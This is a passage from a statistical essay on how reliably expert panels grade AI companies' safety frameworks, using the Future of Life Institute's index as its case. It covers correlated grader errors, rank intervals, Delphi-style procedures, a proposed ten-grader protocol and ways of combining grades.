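Snell (2015), in *Menage a Quoi?*, recommends a much smaller number, five reviewers per application, as a practical optimum. He repeatedly resampled reviews from a postdoctoral fellowship competition and found that chance had large effects with fewer than five reviewers, while each reviewer beyond five cost more and improved the decisions less. This is broadly compatible with the higher figures, because Forscher and colleagues fixed a level of reliability and asked how many reviewers it would take to reach it, while Snell looked for the point where further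 reviewers stop being worth the expense, which a panel can reach and still be unreliable.

Adding graders can make an average worse if the newcomers are less able than the original experts, as *The Calculus of Committee Composition* warns. Suppose an organiser doubles a panel of seven and gives every grade equal weight. If errors are independent and the newcomers' errors have a standard deviation $k$ times that of the first seven, the error variance of the mean changes by a factor of $(1+k^2)/4$. It falls only if $k$ is below $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. Few people know AI safety frameworks well, so an organiser who wants 20 graders may have to recruit people whose errors are large enough to make the average worse.

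### Errors that graders share

All these calculations treat graders' errors as independent. But if one of the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets leaves out an important document, every grader who relies on the sheet misses that document. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company that overstates its precautions could therefore raise all seven grades.

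Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two graders' errors. Each pair of graders then adds something to the variance of the mean, which becomes

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The panel is as precise as a smaller panel of independent graders, with an effective size of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If graders' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging seven graders is about as precise as averaging 7/2.8 = 2.5 independent ones. Twenty graders are equivalent to 3.0 independent ones, and no panel can exceed 1/0.3 = 3.3. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for framework graders, so 0.3 is only an example. Similar grades don't necessarily mean correlated errors, since two graders can agree because they both see that a framework is poor.

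You can't detect a shared error from the grades alone, because it moves all seven together and leaves the spread between them unchanged. If the visible spread is 0.8 and the correlation between graders' errors is 0.3, the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.52, and the true standard error is $\sqrt{0.52^2+0.30^2}$ = 0.60, twice what the usual formula gives. The Spearman-Brown formula counts an error that every grader makes about a framework as part of the framework's quality, so shared errors raise the apparent reliability.

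The remedy is to vary what graders share. Two small teams could each compile their own evidence sheet and give it to different graders, and the gap between their results would show how much the sheet matters. An organiser would probably learn more from this than from adding seven graders who all read the same sheet.

### Which errors cancel

Severity matters more for a pass mark than for a ranking. *Generalizability theory* is a set of methods for dividing the variation in scores among its sources, such as the grader, the domain and the occasion, and working out which sources would distort a particular conclusion, such as a ranking or a pass mark. *Beyond classical metrics* explains the two main kinds of error. Relative error includes only what can change the differences between the things rated. Absolute error also includes whatever raises or lowers all their scores together.

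The same grades can therefore be more reliable for one purpose than for another:

| Comparison | What cancels | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies in one domain, same graders | Graders' severity | Graders' priorities, random error |
| Two companies' overall scores, same graders within each domain | Severity in every domain | Priorities, random error |
| One company in two domains | Severity of people who graded both and were equally strict in each | Severity of everyone else, priorities, random error |
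| One company in two editions | Severity and priorities of returning graders, if these haven't changed | Changes of panel, standards or indicators, random error |
| One company against a fixed standard | Nothing | All of these errors |

Mistakes that graders share about a company remain in every row, unless the row compares two scores for the same company and the mistake affects both equally.

In the NIH experiment, ratings of a proposal's significance needed 17 reviewers to reach a relative reliability of 0.5 and 21 to reach an absolute reliability of 0.5. The four extra reviewers are needed to average out differences in severity. The lower number applies only if the same people review every proposal, which a large funder can't arrange but FLI can, because it has only nine companies to grade.

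An organiser using generalizability theory must also decide whom the graders represent. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, which is about scoring creativity tests, treats its raters as a random sample from an endless supply of interchangeable raters. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* treats the type of rater as fixed, because it compares older adults with the people who answer for them and doesn't generalise to other types.

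The standard error of 0.30 applies if FLI's seven graders represent the whole field. If they represent only themselves, the mean is the panel's opinion, and the only uncertainty is how much their grades would change if they graded again. Readers who take the Index as a verdict on how good the companies are need the first interpretation.

### OpenAI's missing 0.02

FLI appears to round scores down, and all 17 overall scores in the last two editions fit that rule. If FLI rounded to the nearest grade point, six of the nine companies in the 2026 Index would move up one step. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Of the three companies whose failing grades FLI lists among its key findings, only Mistral would still fail. Rounding down is defensible because it guarantees that a company with a C+ averaged at least a C+, but it affects the scorecard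 more than most changes of opinion on the panel could.

OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+. If seven people grade every domain, each grade has a weight of 1/42, so OpenAI would need 42 × 0.02 = 0.84 more grade points. Three one-step rises of 0.3, from one grader or from three, would bring the score to 2.301. Raising one grader's mark in one domain by a full letter would also be enough. If the unrounded score is as low as 2.275, it would take four one-step rises. In a domain with only three graders, the minimum that the Future of Life Institute required in December 2025, raising one grade from C+ to B- would restore OpenAI's C+.

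OpenAI's fall from its C+ in December was only 0.03 points. With a spread of 0.8 and seven graders per domain, the overall score has a standard error of about 0.12 if errors are independent across domains. It could be as high as 0.30 if a grader who is too strict in one domain is equally strict in the rest. Even with the lower figure, the change between editions would have a standard error of about 0.17 if the two panels were independent. The real panels shared six members, which would cancel some of the error, but not nearly enough to make 0.03 meaningful. OpenAI's score was close to a cutoff both times, and the fall is no reason to think that its safety practices got worse.

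Changes in the panel could easily account for it. If everyone grades every domain and one newcomer is a quarter of a letter stricter than the others, every company's score falls by 0.25/7 = 0.036. Seven of the eight companies in both editions lost points, with a median change of −0.09, so OpenAI did better than most. A slightly stricter panel would produce that pattern, but so would a real decline across the industry, and FLI reports that several companies weakened their commitments to pause. The two new indicators for current harms could also have contributed. FLI could see how much of the change came from the panel by asking the current graders to regrade a few of the December evidence sheets.

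Larger changes in single domains are also uncertain. OpenAI's grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+, a drop of between 0.3 and 1.0 points before rounding. For two independent panels with the same spread, the 95% interval for a change in one domain is about ±0.9 points.

### Rank intervals

League tables give each company a single place, however small the gaps between scores. Kaplan and colleagues showed that this can be misleading, using five of their movie proposals with mean scores between 3.46 and 3.64. They added raters one at a time, up to 40, and recalculated the order each time. Some proposals that ranked well with fewer than ten raters ended up near the bottom, and one that started badly ranked first after 25. A single extra rater could change the order considerably. Even the final order is unreliable, because with 40 raters and a standard deviation of 1, each mean has a standard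 error of 0.16, almost as large as the whole range of scores.

A *rank interval* is the range of places a company could plausibly hold. The calculation starts with the smallest gap between two companies that chance is unlikely to explain. A company's best possible place is just below the companies that lead it by at least that gap, and its worst is just above those that trail it by at least that gap.

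For the 2026 Index, suppose that seven people grade every company in every domain with a standard deviation of 0.8, and that a sixth of the variance in their grades is severity, as in the NeurIPS scores. Severity cancels when two companies are compared, which leaves a variance of 0.54. The gap between the companies then has a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.54/7}$ = 0.39 in one domain. If errors are independent across the six domains, the standard error of the overall gap is 0.39/√6 = 0.16, and a gap is clear when it exceeds 1.96 × 0.16 = 0.31. If graders who favour a company favour it equally in every domain, averaging across domains doesn't reduce the error, and the gap has to exceed 0.77.

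| Company | Score | Published place | Rank interval, errors independent across domains | Rank interval, same errors in every domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 1 | 1–3 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 2–3 | 1–4 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 4 | 3–7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | 5–7 | 4–9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 6 | 5–7 | 4–9 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | 5–8 | 4–9 |
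| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | 7–9 | 5–9 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | 8–9 | 5–9 |

The correct values probably lie between those in the last two columns, since graders are likely to carry some of their opinion of a company from one domain to the next. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stay ahead of the five lowest companies in both columns, but the order among the three is much less certain. The calculation is least reliable for the lower half of the table, because the coded grades of a company with mostly Fs can't have a spread close to 0.8.

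There are also 36 pairs of companies, and testing each at the 5% level will sometimes find a difference between two that are equally good. To keep the chance of any such mistake below 5%, the gap would have to exceed about 0.51 in the more favourable case, so Anthropic's 0.38 lead over OpenAI would no longer count as clear.

FLI could use its real grades instead of the assumed spread. It would draw seven graders at random from its panel, allowing repeats, and recalculate the whole table from their grades. After several thousand repetitions, a company's rank interval is the range that contains its place 95% of the time. With only seven people to draw from, the intervals would be slightly too narrow, and they would leave out any error the whole panel shares.

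## Experiments on how panels are run

Adding graders does little to reduce errors that the whole panel shares, and there may be no other qualified graders. An organiser can still decide how to word the labels, whether graders practise, what they know about the companies, and when they hear one another's opinions. That timing can determine whether ten grades represent ten independent opinions or only one or two.

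### What the labels say

NIH reviewers score grant applications from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), each with its own adjective. The NIH does not define the difference between "exceptional" and "outstanding", so that reviewers can use their own judgment. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) analysed recordings of Pier's four mock NIH panels and found that reviewers negotiated what the numbers meant. One reviewer gave a lukewarm summary of an application and scored it 4, but a colleague thought the summary sounded more like a 5. The reviewer replied by listing the application's strengths, and agreed when she asked whether he was using the 4 to encourage the applicants.

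Making a question more specific can change people's answers a lot. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, cite a 1940 survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% said yes when the question specified letting radicals hold meetings and express their views. "Radicals" is a loaded word, which probably explains part of the drop, but many people had clearly agreed to the first question without that case in mind. Graders who all think a framework needs "adequate oversight" could disagree just as much about what that means.

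In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave 272 experts much more detailed labels for judging 24 risks from AI. Each of the five severity levels has a description for each of ten kinds of harm. For example, "catastrophic" means more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in financial losses. The detailed descriptions also caused problems. People testing the survey found the original financial threshold of $10 billion too low, and raising it left a loss of $50 billion without a level. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that permanent authoritarian rule, which shares the top level with a million deaths, is closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

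Both studies show how labels can fail, but neither measured how much better descriptions would help, because neither compared described labels with bare ones on the same material. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses had a description for every level and still disagreed, partly because one description combined two different faults. For safety frameworks, I expect the most useful labels to describe one feature each and quote a real passage that earned the grade. The label for a B in oversight might quote a framework that lets a named body outside the product team stop a launch, though companies could then copy the passage.

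### Practice before grading

Few trials have tested training for peer reviewers, and they seldom measure agreement. Experience alone doesn't produce agreement. All 42 reviewers in Pier and colleagues' study had previously reviewed for the NIH, yet they agreed very little before discussion. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, and their agreement was similarly poor.

Training can also raise agreement for the wrong reason. If a trainer corrects everyone who undervalues numerical thresholds, the graders will agree more closely because they have adopted the trainer's priorities. It is safer to use practice grading to test the labels. Saeri and colleagues had six experts think aloud while completing a draft of their survey, and learned from this that the financial threshold was too low. Framework graders could think aloud while grading a company outside the ranking, such as Cohere,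 so that they don't discuss the real cases before grading them.

### Narrow criteria and the halo effect

NIH reviewers score five criteria, such as significance and approach, as well as overall impact. Separate scores show what a grader is rewarding, but they may not be independent judgments because of the *halo effect*, in which a good general impression raises the score on every criterion. A grader who admires a company's research might read its vague promise of an audit generously and a rival's identical promise with suspicion.

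The halo effect removes much of the benefit of averaging over criteria, just as shared errors limit the benefit of adding graders. If one grader's errors on seven criteria have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the seven marks reduces error less than averaging two independent marks would.

Similar marks across criteria don't prove a halo effect, because the company may be good on all of them. An organiser can check by comparing two correlations. The first is between one grader's marks for thresholds and the same grader's marks for oversight. The second is between one grader's marks for thresholds and a different grader's marks for oversight. Real quality raises both correlations, while a grader's personal impression of the company raises only the first.

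Experts can also rank items differently when asked for a general verdict than when asked narrower questions. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI came 8th when experts picked their three main concerns, but 20th when they estimated severity. Differences in who answered may also have contributed, because everyone picked concerns, but only people who claimed relevant expertise estimated severity.

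### Company names and ties

Pier and colleagues replaced the names in every application with pseudonyms and altered other identifying details. Reviewers still disagreed, so knowing the applicants can't have been the main cause of the disagreement. But no panel saw the real names, so the study can't show whether hiding them makes scores fairer.

Hiding a company's identity is much harder with safety frameworks, because anyone qualified to grade Anthropic's policy will probably recognise it from its structure and vocabulary. Short extracts on a single criterion are easier to disguise. The organiser can test the disguise by asking graders to guess the company, and it has failed if they guess right most of the time.

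Personal ties are a more practical concern. At the Australian Research Council, assessors nominated by applicants gave higher ratings than assessors chosen by the council. The pool of AI safety experts is small, and the same people appear repeatedly. For example, Jessica Newman, a former grader for the Future of Life Institute, and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI both helped write the 272-expert study.

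Letting graders skip companies to which they have ties, the usual remedy for conflicts of interest, can cause an error as large as the one it prevents. On a panel of ten, a grader who grades a friend's company one letter too high raises its mean by 0.1 of a letter. If that grader instead skips the company but is one letter more severe than the other graders, every other company's mean falls by 0.1, which gives the friend's company the same advantage. It is better to remove the grader from the whole comparison, or to publish the results with and without all of that grader's grades.

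### Delphi, RAND/UCLA and IDEA

In all three procedures, experts give private judgments, see where they disagree, and then give private judgments again. The procedures differ mainly in how much the experts talk between the two rounds.

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s. In the classical version, panellists first list the issues that matter, and the organiser turns the list into a questionnaire. Each panellist answers it alone, then sees the median and the range of the middle half of the answers. Anyone outside that range may have to give an anonymous reason. Everyone can then revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers are stable. The panel's result is the mean or median of the final answers. Stable answers can still be far apart, and Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds to force agreement.

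The *RAND/UCLA method* was designed to decide when a medical procedure is appropriate. Staff review the evidence and write a list of specific patient scenarios. A panel, typically of nine doctors, privately rates each scenario from 1 (harm far outweighs benefit) to 9 (benefit far outweighs harm). The doctors then meet, see how their own ratings compare with the panel's, discuss the differences with a moderator, and rate again in private. The procedure is classed as appropriate for a scenario if the median rating is 7 to 9, but as uncertain if the panel is split, whatever the median. Under a common rule for nine panellists, a split means at least three ratings of 1 to 3 and at least three of 7 to 9. Applying that rule to framework grades would distinguish a C on which graders agree from a C that averages As and Fs.

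*IDEA* stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts research a question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. They then see everyone's estimates without names and discuss the reasons for them and any ambiguity in the question. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines the second estimates mathematically. A framework grader could likewise report "C, but possibly D or B". Two graders with ranges of D to B and C to A might both accept a C, while ranges of F to D and B to A indicate a real disagreement.

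### Better answers or only closer ones

Rowe and Wright reviewed studies that compared Delphi groups with the average of independent judgments. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, and two found no substantial difference. But only five of the 12 reported significant improvements, and two of those five may have used the same data. In the other seven, Delphi was better only under some conditions, more often than not, or by an insignificant margin. Delphi also outperformed ordinary meetings in five studies, did worse in one, and tied in two. However, Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

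The type of feedback seems to matter. In some experiments, groups that answered again without seeing anyone else's answers did at least as well as groups that saw averages, so part of Delphi's gain may come from taking a second look. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave groups averages, written reasons or no feedback. People who saw reasons changed their answers less often, but their changes tended to be improvements, and their accuracy rose the most. Written reasons can direct a grader to a paragraph they missed, whereas an average shows only which way the others lean.

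In a study of computing staff and naval personnel, panels became more accurate over successive rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on other questions. This supports the institute's practice of having people grade only domains they know.

Most of these experiments used forecasts or general-knowledge questions, which have correct answers. Some questions about frameworks also have correct answers, such as whether a document gives an outside body the power to stop a launch. But there is no answer key for whether that power matters more than precise thresholds, so Delphi's record of accuracy is little evidence of how well the method handles that question.

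Open discussion has a weaker record. When RAND tested student groups on general-knowledge questions in 1968, face-to-face discussion made their estimates less accurate more often than not. In grant review, *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. *A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion in teleconference and face-to-face* found that scores often became less favorable after discussion and that the length of discussion made little difference. Neither grant-review result shows whether the new scores were more accurate. Meeting in person may not be worth the expense, since *What makes an effective grants peer reviewer* found little conclusive evidence that it works better than meeting remotely.

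In the four NIH panels, discussion narrowed the gap between an application's highest and lowest reviewer scores within a panel from about two points to about one. But the average gap between panels' scores for the same application rose from 0.71 to 1.31 points. Pier and colleagues had expected discussion to narrow both gaps. The comparison between panels covered only 12 applications, and the rise narrowly missed significance at the usual 5% level.

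We would expect a rise of about that size if reviewers adopted one another's opinions. Averaging three independent reviewers reduces the error by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, compared with a single reviewer. If all three adopt the opinion of one of them, their average is no more accurate than that one reviewer, and the gaps between panels grow by the same factor. The observed gaps grew by a factor of 1.31/0.71 = 1.8. If reviewers had instead moved to their panel's average, the gaps would not have changed.

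One application, which the study calls "Molloy", shows how quickly this can happen. Two panels began with the same preliminary average, 3.0. In one, all three reviewers announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very high score, and the reviewers changed their scores to 5 one after another. That panel's final score was 5.0 and the other's was 3.0. The chair may have been right about the application, but the three 5s were not independent judgments.

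The NIH's rules also produce some agreement mechanically. Panel members who haven't been assigned an application are expected to score within the range set by its three assigned reviewers, and to say so if they score outside it. Including their scores raised Krippendorff's alpha within panels from 0.55 to 0.67, but this increase isn't good evidence that discussion persuaded them.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

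Saeri and colleagues ran a large Delphi study on AI risk from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. They used five-point scales to judge how vulnerable various groups and industries are to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. To judge severity, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels. Because experts answered most questions only in areas they knew, between 34 and 163 people covered each risk. Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's answers and anonymous written reasons, with summaries.

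The paper reports the final ratings but not how much they changed between rounds, so it can't show what effect the feedback had. The drop in average severity it reports, 0.36 to 0.53 points, is between a scenario with extra safety measures and one without. The data are public, so others could calculate the change between rounds. Small changes would still be hard to interpret, because the survey filled in each expert's previous answers, and the ratings can't distinguish experts who reconsidered and kept their views from those who just clicked through.

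Saeri and colleagues define consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The researchers conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable.

The rule itself could produce much of that contrast. Suppose experts' impressions have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and each expert picks the nearest label. If the impressions centre on 5, 73% of experts choose 5 and 97% choose 4 or 5, which counts as consensus. If they centre on 3, 94% choose 2, 3 or 4, but only 47% choose 3, so there is no consensus. The experts' impressions vary equally in both cases, but at the top of the scale everyone with an impression above 4.5 has to choose 5.

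How much this matters depends on which rule was used for the published counts. The supplement gives the second threshold as 50% instead of 60%, and the figure captions mention only the 90% condition. Under that condition alone, both cases in the example would count as consensus. The low value of 14% would then suggest that experts' impressions of most "moderately vulnerable" items varied more than in the example.

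A panel of ten framework graders would have the same problem with an F. If their impressions had the same spread and consensus required at least seven of them to give the median grade, they would reach consensus about 73% of the time on a framework in the middle of that example's F range, and about 12% of the time on a typical C. Publishing how many graders gave each letter avoids the problem.

Saeri and colleagues also regard disagreements over vulnerability as largely factual, so better evidence could resolve them, and disagreements over responsibility as largely about values. Framework graders could sort their own disagreements the same way, correcting factual mistakes and leaving differences in priorities visible.

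### A protocol for ten graders

Alaga and colleagues proposed grading frameworks through a Delphi study with a workshop. The version below follows that outline but keeps the grades independent for longer. Its steps on feedback have the most experimental support, while those on halo effects and ties are based mainly on the calculations above.

1. Recruit ten people with different specialisms, and exclude anyone a graded company pays. For weaker ties, publish the results with and without that grader. Rowe and Wright recommend 5 to 20 experts with varied knowledge, and the studies they cite found no clear difference in accuracy between panels of five and eleven, so a grader with a serious conflict isn't worth keeping for the sake of numbers.

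2. Write a description of each letter for each criterion, covering one feature at a time and quoting a real passage. Have two or three people who won't be grading try the descriptions while thinking aloud, as in the pilot for the 272-expert study.

3. Let the graders practise on a company outside the ranking. Rewrite any label they interpret differently, but don't press them to agree about what matters most.

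4. Have each grader finish one criterion for all the companies before starting the next, to weaken the halo effect, and give each grader a different order of companies. With seven criteria and nine companies, that means 63 grades, or about ten and a half hours at ten minutes each. For every grade, ask for a lowest and highest plausible letter, as in IDEA, and a short reason with a page reference.

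5. Save these grades before anyone sees another grader's work, and calculate reliability from them. Pier and colleagues' results show why agreement after discussion is a poor substitute.

6. Show everyone the number of graders who gave each letter, together with all the anonymous reasons. Reasons improved accuracy more than averages did in Rowe and Wright's experiment. Ask graders to report factual mistakes first, and send the corrections to the whole panel.

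7. Discuss only the cases where grades differ by two letters or more, in two separate groups of five. If each group converged completely, the panel would still have two independent opinions instead of one. The moderator should have no vote and should never comment on whether a grade seems high or low, since one such remark moved three reviewers in the "Molloy" case.

8. Have everyone grade again in private, on a blank form. Hold a third round only if a factual question is still open, and publish the counts for each letter from both rounds, separately for the two groups. If one group's average for a company rises by half a letter and the other's falls by half a letter, readers can see that the company's grade depended on who was in the room.

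## Ways of combining grades, compared on the same data

The method used to combine grades can decide which framework comes first. Framework X, from the argument about coding, has seven Cs. Framework Y has an A, two Bs, a C, a D and two Fs. X has the higher mean under the usual coding, but a coding with bigger steps between the top grades reverses the order. Other simple methods also give conflicting results for these fourteen grades.

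### Simple methods applied to X and Y

| Method | X | Y | Result | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (A = 4 to F = 0) | 2.00 | 1.86 | X ahead | Whether the panel agreed or split |
| Median | C | C | Tie | Everything but the middle grade |
| Majority judgment | C, then C | C, then D | X ahead | The sizes of the steps between letters |
| Grader by grader | 3 wins | 3 wins | Tie, with one draw | How much better, and whether either is any good |
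| Share at C or above | 100% | 57% | X ahead | Differences on the same side of the cut |
| Share at B or above | 0% | 43% | Y ahead | The same |

The *median* is the middle grade when the grades are put in order. *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) points out that a majority would reject any higher grade, and at least half would reject any lower one. Four of Y's seven graders think a B is too high, and four think a D is too low. As Stevens pointed out, recoding the letters doesn't change the median.

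The median also gives graders less reason to exaggerate. The grader who gave Y a D can't lower Y's median by switching to an F, but the switch would lower Y's mean by 0.14. *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007) proves that among rules meeting a few basic conditions, such as treating all graders alike, only those that pick a grade by its position in the sorted list have both advantages.

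The median is less precise than the mean. If graders' impressions follow a bell curve, the median of seven grades is about as precise as the mean of 4.8 grades. The median can also jump when a panel is split. Y's median is set by a single C. If that grader had chosen a B, the median would have risen a whole letter, while the mean would have risen only to 2.00. Ties are also common. *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023) notes that with six labels, at least two of any seven candidates must share a grade.

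*Majority judgment*, devised by Balinski and Laraki, breaks such ties by removing the median grade from each framework and comparing the medians of the rest, repeatedly if necessary. X has six Cs left, so its second grade is a C. Y has A, B, B, D, F and F left, with B and D in the middle. The rule takes the lower of the two, so Y's second grade is a D and X wins.

If the rule took the higher one, Y would win. Balinski and Laraki choose the lower because it rewards consensus: X's remaining Cs all lie strictly between Y's two middle grades, so X should come out ahead. A cautious regulator might agree, but this is a preference about disagreement and not something the grades establish. *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) describes three other tie-breaks, by Fabre, which compare the share of graders above the median with the share below. Y has three graders on each side and X has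 none on either, so the two stay level. (One of the formulas divides by zero for X.)

Unlike the mean, the median also doesn't cancel out a grader's severity when frameworks are compared. If three graders give framework M a B, a C and a D, respectively, and framework N a C, a B and a D, both medians are C. If the first grader had been a letter stricter throughout, M would have C, C and D, and N would have D, B and D. M's median would then be C and N's would be D, though their means would still be equal.

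Counting how many graders prefer one framework to another removes the effect of differences in grader severity, because it compares each grade only with others by the same person. But it treats slight and strong preferences alike, and with three or more frameworks it may not produce a ranking. If one grader ranks three frameworks U, V, W from best to worst, a second ranks them V, W, U, and a third ranks them W, U, V, then two of the three graders prefer U to V, two prefer V to W, and two prefer W to U.

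Threshold shares measure what proportion of graders think a framework meets a given standard. Organisers have to choose the standard before they see the grades, because the choice can change which framework does better. Here, a threshold of C favours X and a threshold of B favours Y. The shares are also imprecise with only seven graders. If the graders are a random sample of experts, Y's 57% at C or above has a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 90%, and X's 100% has one of 59% to 100%.

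The number of graders who gave each letter is enough to calculate the mean, the median, majority judgment and every threshold share. The grader-by-grader count and the models that estimate severity require each person's grades listed together, under anonymous labels if necessary.

### Models of quality and severity

The ordered-probit model, which turns latent quality into letters through thresholds, can include a term for each grader's severity. If $q_i$ is the quality of framework $i$, $\alpha_g$ is the severity of grader $g$ and $\theta_k$ is the threshold above label $k$, then

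$$P(\text{label } k \text{ or lower})=\Phi(\theta_k-q_i+\alpha_g)$$

This is a *cumulative mixed model*. It is cumulative because it models the probability of a given label or anything below it, and mixed because it combines fixed thresholds with quality and severity values that each follow a bell curve whose spread the model estimates. If the C band starts at 1.5, a framework of quality 2.0 gets a C or better from 69% of graders with average severity, but from 31% of graders who are one unit stricter. A D from a very strict grader therefore counts less against a framework than a D from a lenient one.

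The *many-facet Rasch model* is a close relative from educational testing. *DRIVE-T* (2025), which concerns tests of how well people read charts, uses it to separate an examinee's skill, a task's difficulty and a rater's severity. For frameworks, the usual form is

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}=q_i-\beta_c-\alpha_g-\tau_k$$

where $\beta_c$ is the difficulty of getting a high grade on criterion $c$ and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step from label $k-1$ to label $k$. If the right-hand side is zero, the two labels are equally likely. If it is 1, the higher label is 2.7 times as likely.

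Both models need each grader's separate grades, and different graders have to grade some of the same companies. If one group grades Anthropic and OpenAI while another grades Meta and Mistral, a gap between the pairs could come from the quality of the frameworks or the severity of the graders, and no calculation can separate the two. A few people who grade all four companies would make it possible to compare the groups' severity. If everyone grades every company, severity already cancels out when the means are compared, so correcting for it will rarely change the order much.

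A small panel provides little data for the number of quantities these models estimate. Seven graders and nine companies produce 63 grades in one domain. On the Future of Life Institute's 13-label scale, the cumulative model has nine company qualities, seven grader severities and twelve thresholds, or 26 free quantities after fixing two zero points. Each company receives only seven grades. Even if those grades recorded the graders' impressions exactly, and the impressions had errors with a standard deviation of one unit, the 95% interval for a company's quality would be about ±0.74 units.

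A Bayesian version combines the grades with a *prior*, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the grades. Seven Fs, for example, set no lower limit on a framework's quality. If the F band ends at 0.5 and graders have average severity and an error of one unit, a prior centred on 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1 gives an estimated quality of about −0.7. Raising the prior's standard deviation to 2 lowers the estimate to about −1.7. That change in the prior alone moves the estimate by about a whole letter band, at the bottom of the scale where many real grades lie.

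Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, applied such models to real grant panels. They assumed that about 95% of assessors would be within one point of average severity on a six-point scale. In the humanities panel, 14 members scored 11 proposals, and the estimated variance in quality was 0.14, with a 90% interval from 0.06 to 0.34. The top of that interval is nearly six times the bottom, even though the panel had twice as many graders as the Future of Life Institute has and a similar number of things to grade. The estimate came from a model that treats scores as numbers, which has fewer quantities to estimate than the ordinal version.

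They also ran a simulation, in which the true order was known. Ten assessors scored 50 proposals, and the researchers measured the squared distance between each proposal's estimated and true place:

| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error in places |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 4.31 | 2.08 |
| Model treating scores as numbers | 3.72 | 1.93 |
| Ordinal model | 3.81 | 1.95 |
| Ordinal model with a different error spread for each proposal | 3.52 | 1.88 |

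All three models beat the average, but the best of them gained only a fifth of a place among 50 proposals. Up to a fifth of the scores were missing at random, which favours models that adjust for who graded what. Heyard and colleagues recommend the model that treats scores as numbers because it is simpler and did nearly as well. But their simulation spaced the thresholds evenly, so it is weak evidence about letter grades with uneven steps, where an ordinal model should help most.

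The models also make assumptions that may not hold for real grades. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises common versions for assuming that quality follows a bell curve, that a grader is equally severe towards everyone, and that severity doesn't depend on the order of grading. Quality among the nine companies probably doesn't follow a bell curve, since some have long frameworks and others have none. One severity figure per grader may not be enough either, since the psychiatrist was strict about boundaries and lenient about harm.

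### Comparing frameworks two at a time

Instead of choosing letters, graders can compare two frameworks at a time and say which is better. The *Bradley-Terry model* turns the results into a scale. Each framework has a strength $b$, and the probability that a grader prefers $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{b_i}}{e^{b_i}+e^{b_j}}$$

A framework whose strength is 1.1 higher than another's should win about three in four comparisons between them. If the panel's grades for X and Y were the only data, each would have three wins and their strengths would be equal.

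Comparing companies in pairs doesn't require converting letter grades to numbers or a shared idea of what a C is, but graders have to make many more judgments. Nine companies form 36 pairs, so the seven-criterion protocol for ten graders would require 252 comparisons from each grader instead of 63 grades. At ten minutes each, that is 42 hours instead of ten and a half. Comparisons should get faster once a grader knows the documents, though probably not four times as fast.

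The main benefit of sorting all nine frameworks from best to worst is that it saves time, because each sort implies the results of all 36 pairwise comparisons. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for reforming conference review, estimates that sorting ten short summaries takes an hour, compared with two and a half hours for scoring them. In its simulations, the Bradley-Terry model and a simple average of ranks placed papers equally well. But nobody has measured how accurately reviewers sort such summaries, and safety frameworks are much longer. The proposal also cites a result by Wang and Shah that methods using scores can outperform any method using only the ranking, even if reviewers' scales are badly distorted.

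Rankings can also supplement scores. In simulated conference reviews, *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) used reviewers' rankings to adjust the average scores, which brought them closer to the papers' true quality. The gain may be smaller in practice, because a grader who misreads a framework will probably get both its grade and its rank wrong.

Tests on existing ratings give mixed support to paired methods. *Better than Average* (2021), which deals with language software, favours the Bradley-Terry model over the mean and median because it compares two systems on the same test items and is more robust. *How should we aggregate ratings?* (2024) checked how often several methods agreed with the majority of users who had rated both items in a pair, though such agreement doesn't prove accuracy. The plain average agreed 85.5% of the time, an estimator that adjusts for personal rating scales 85.2%,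 and the Bradley-Terry model 49.8%, no better than chance. The Bradley-Terry result is surprisingly poor for a model fitted to those same comparisons, and may reflect a problem in the data or the fitting.

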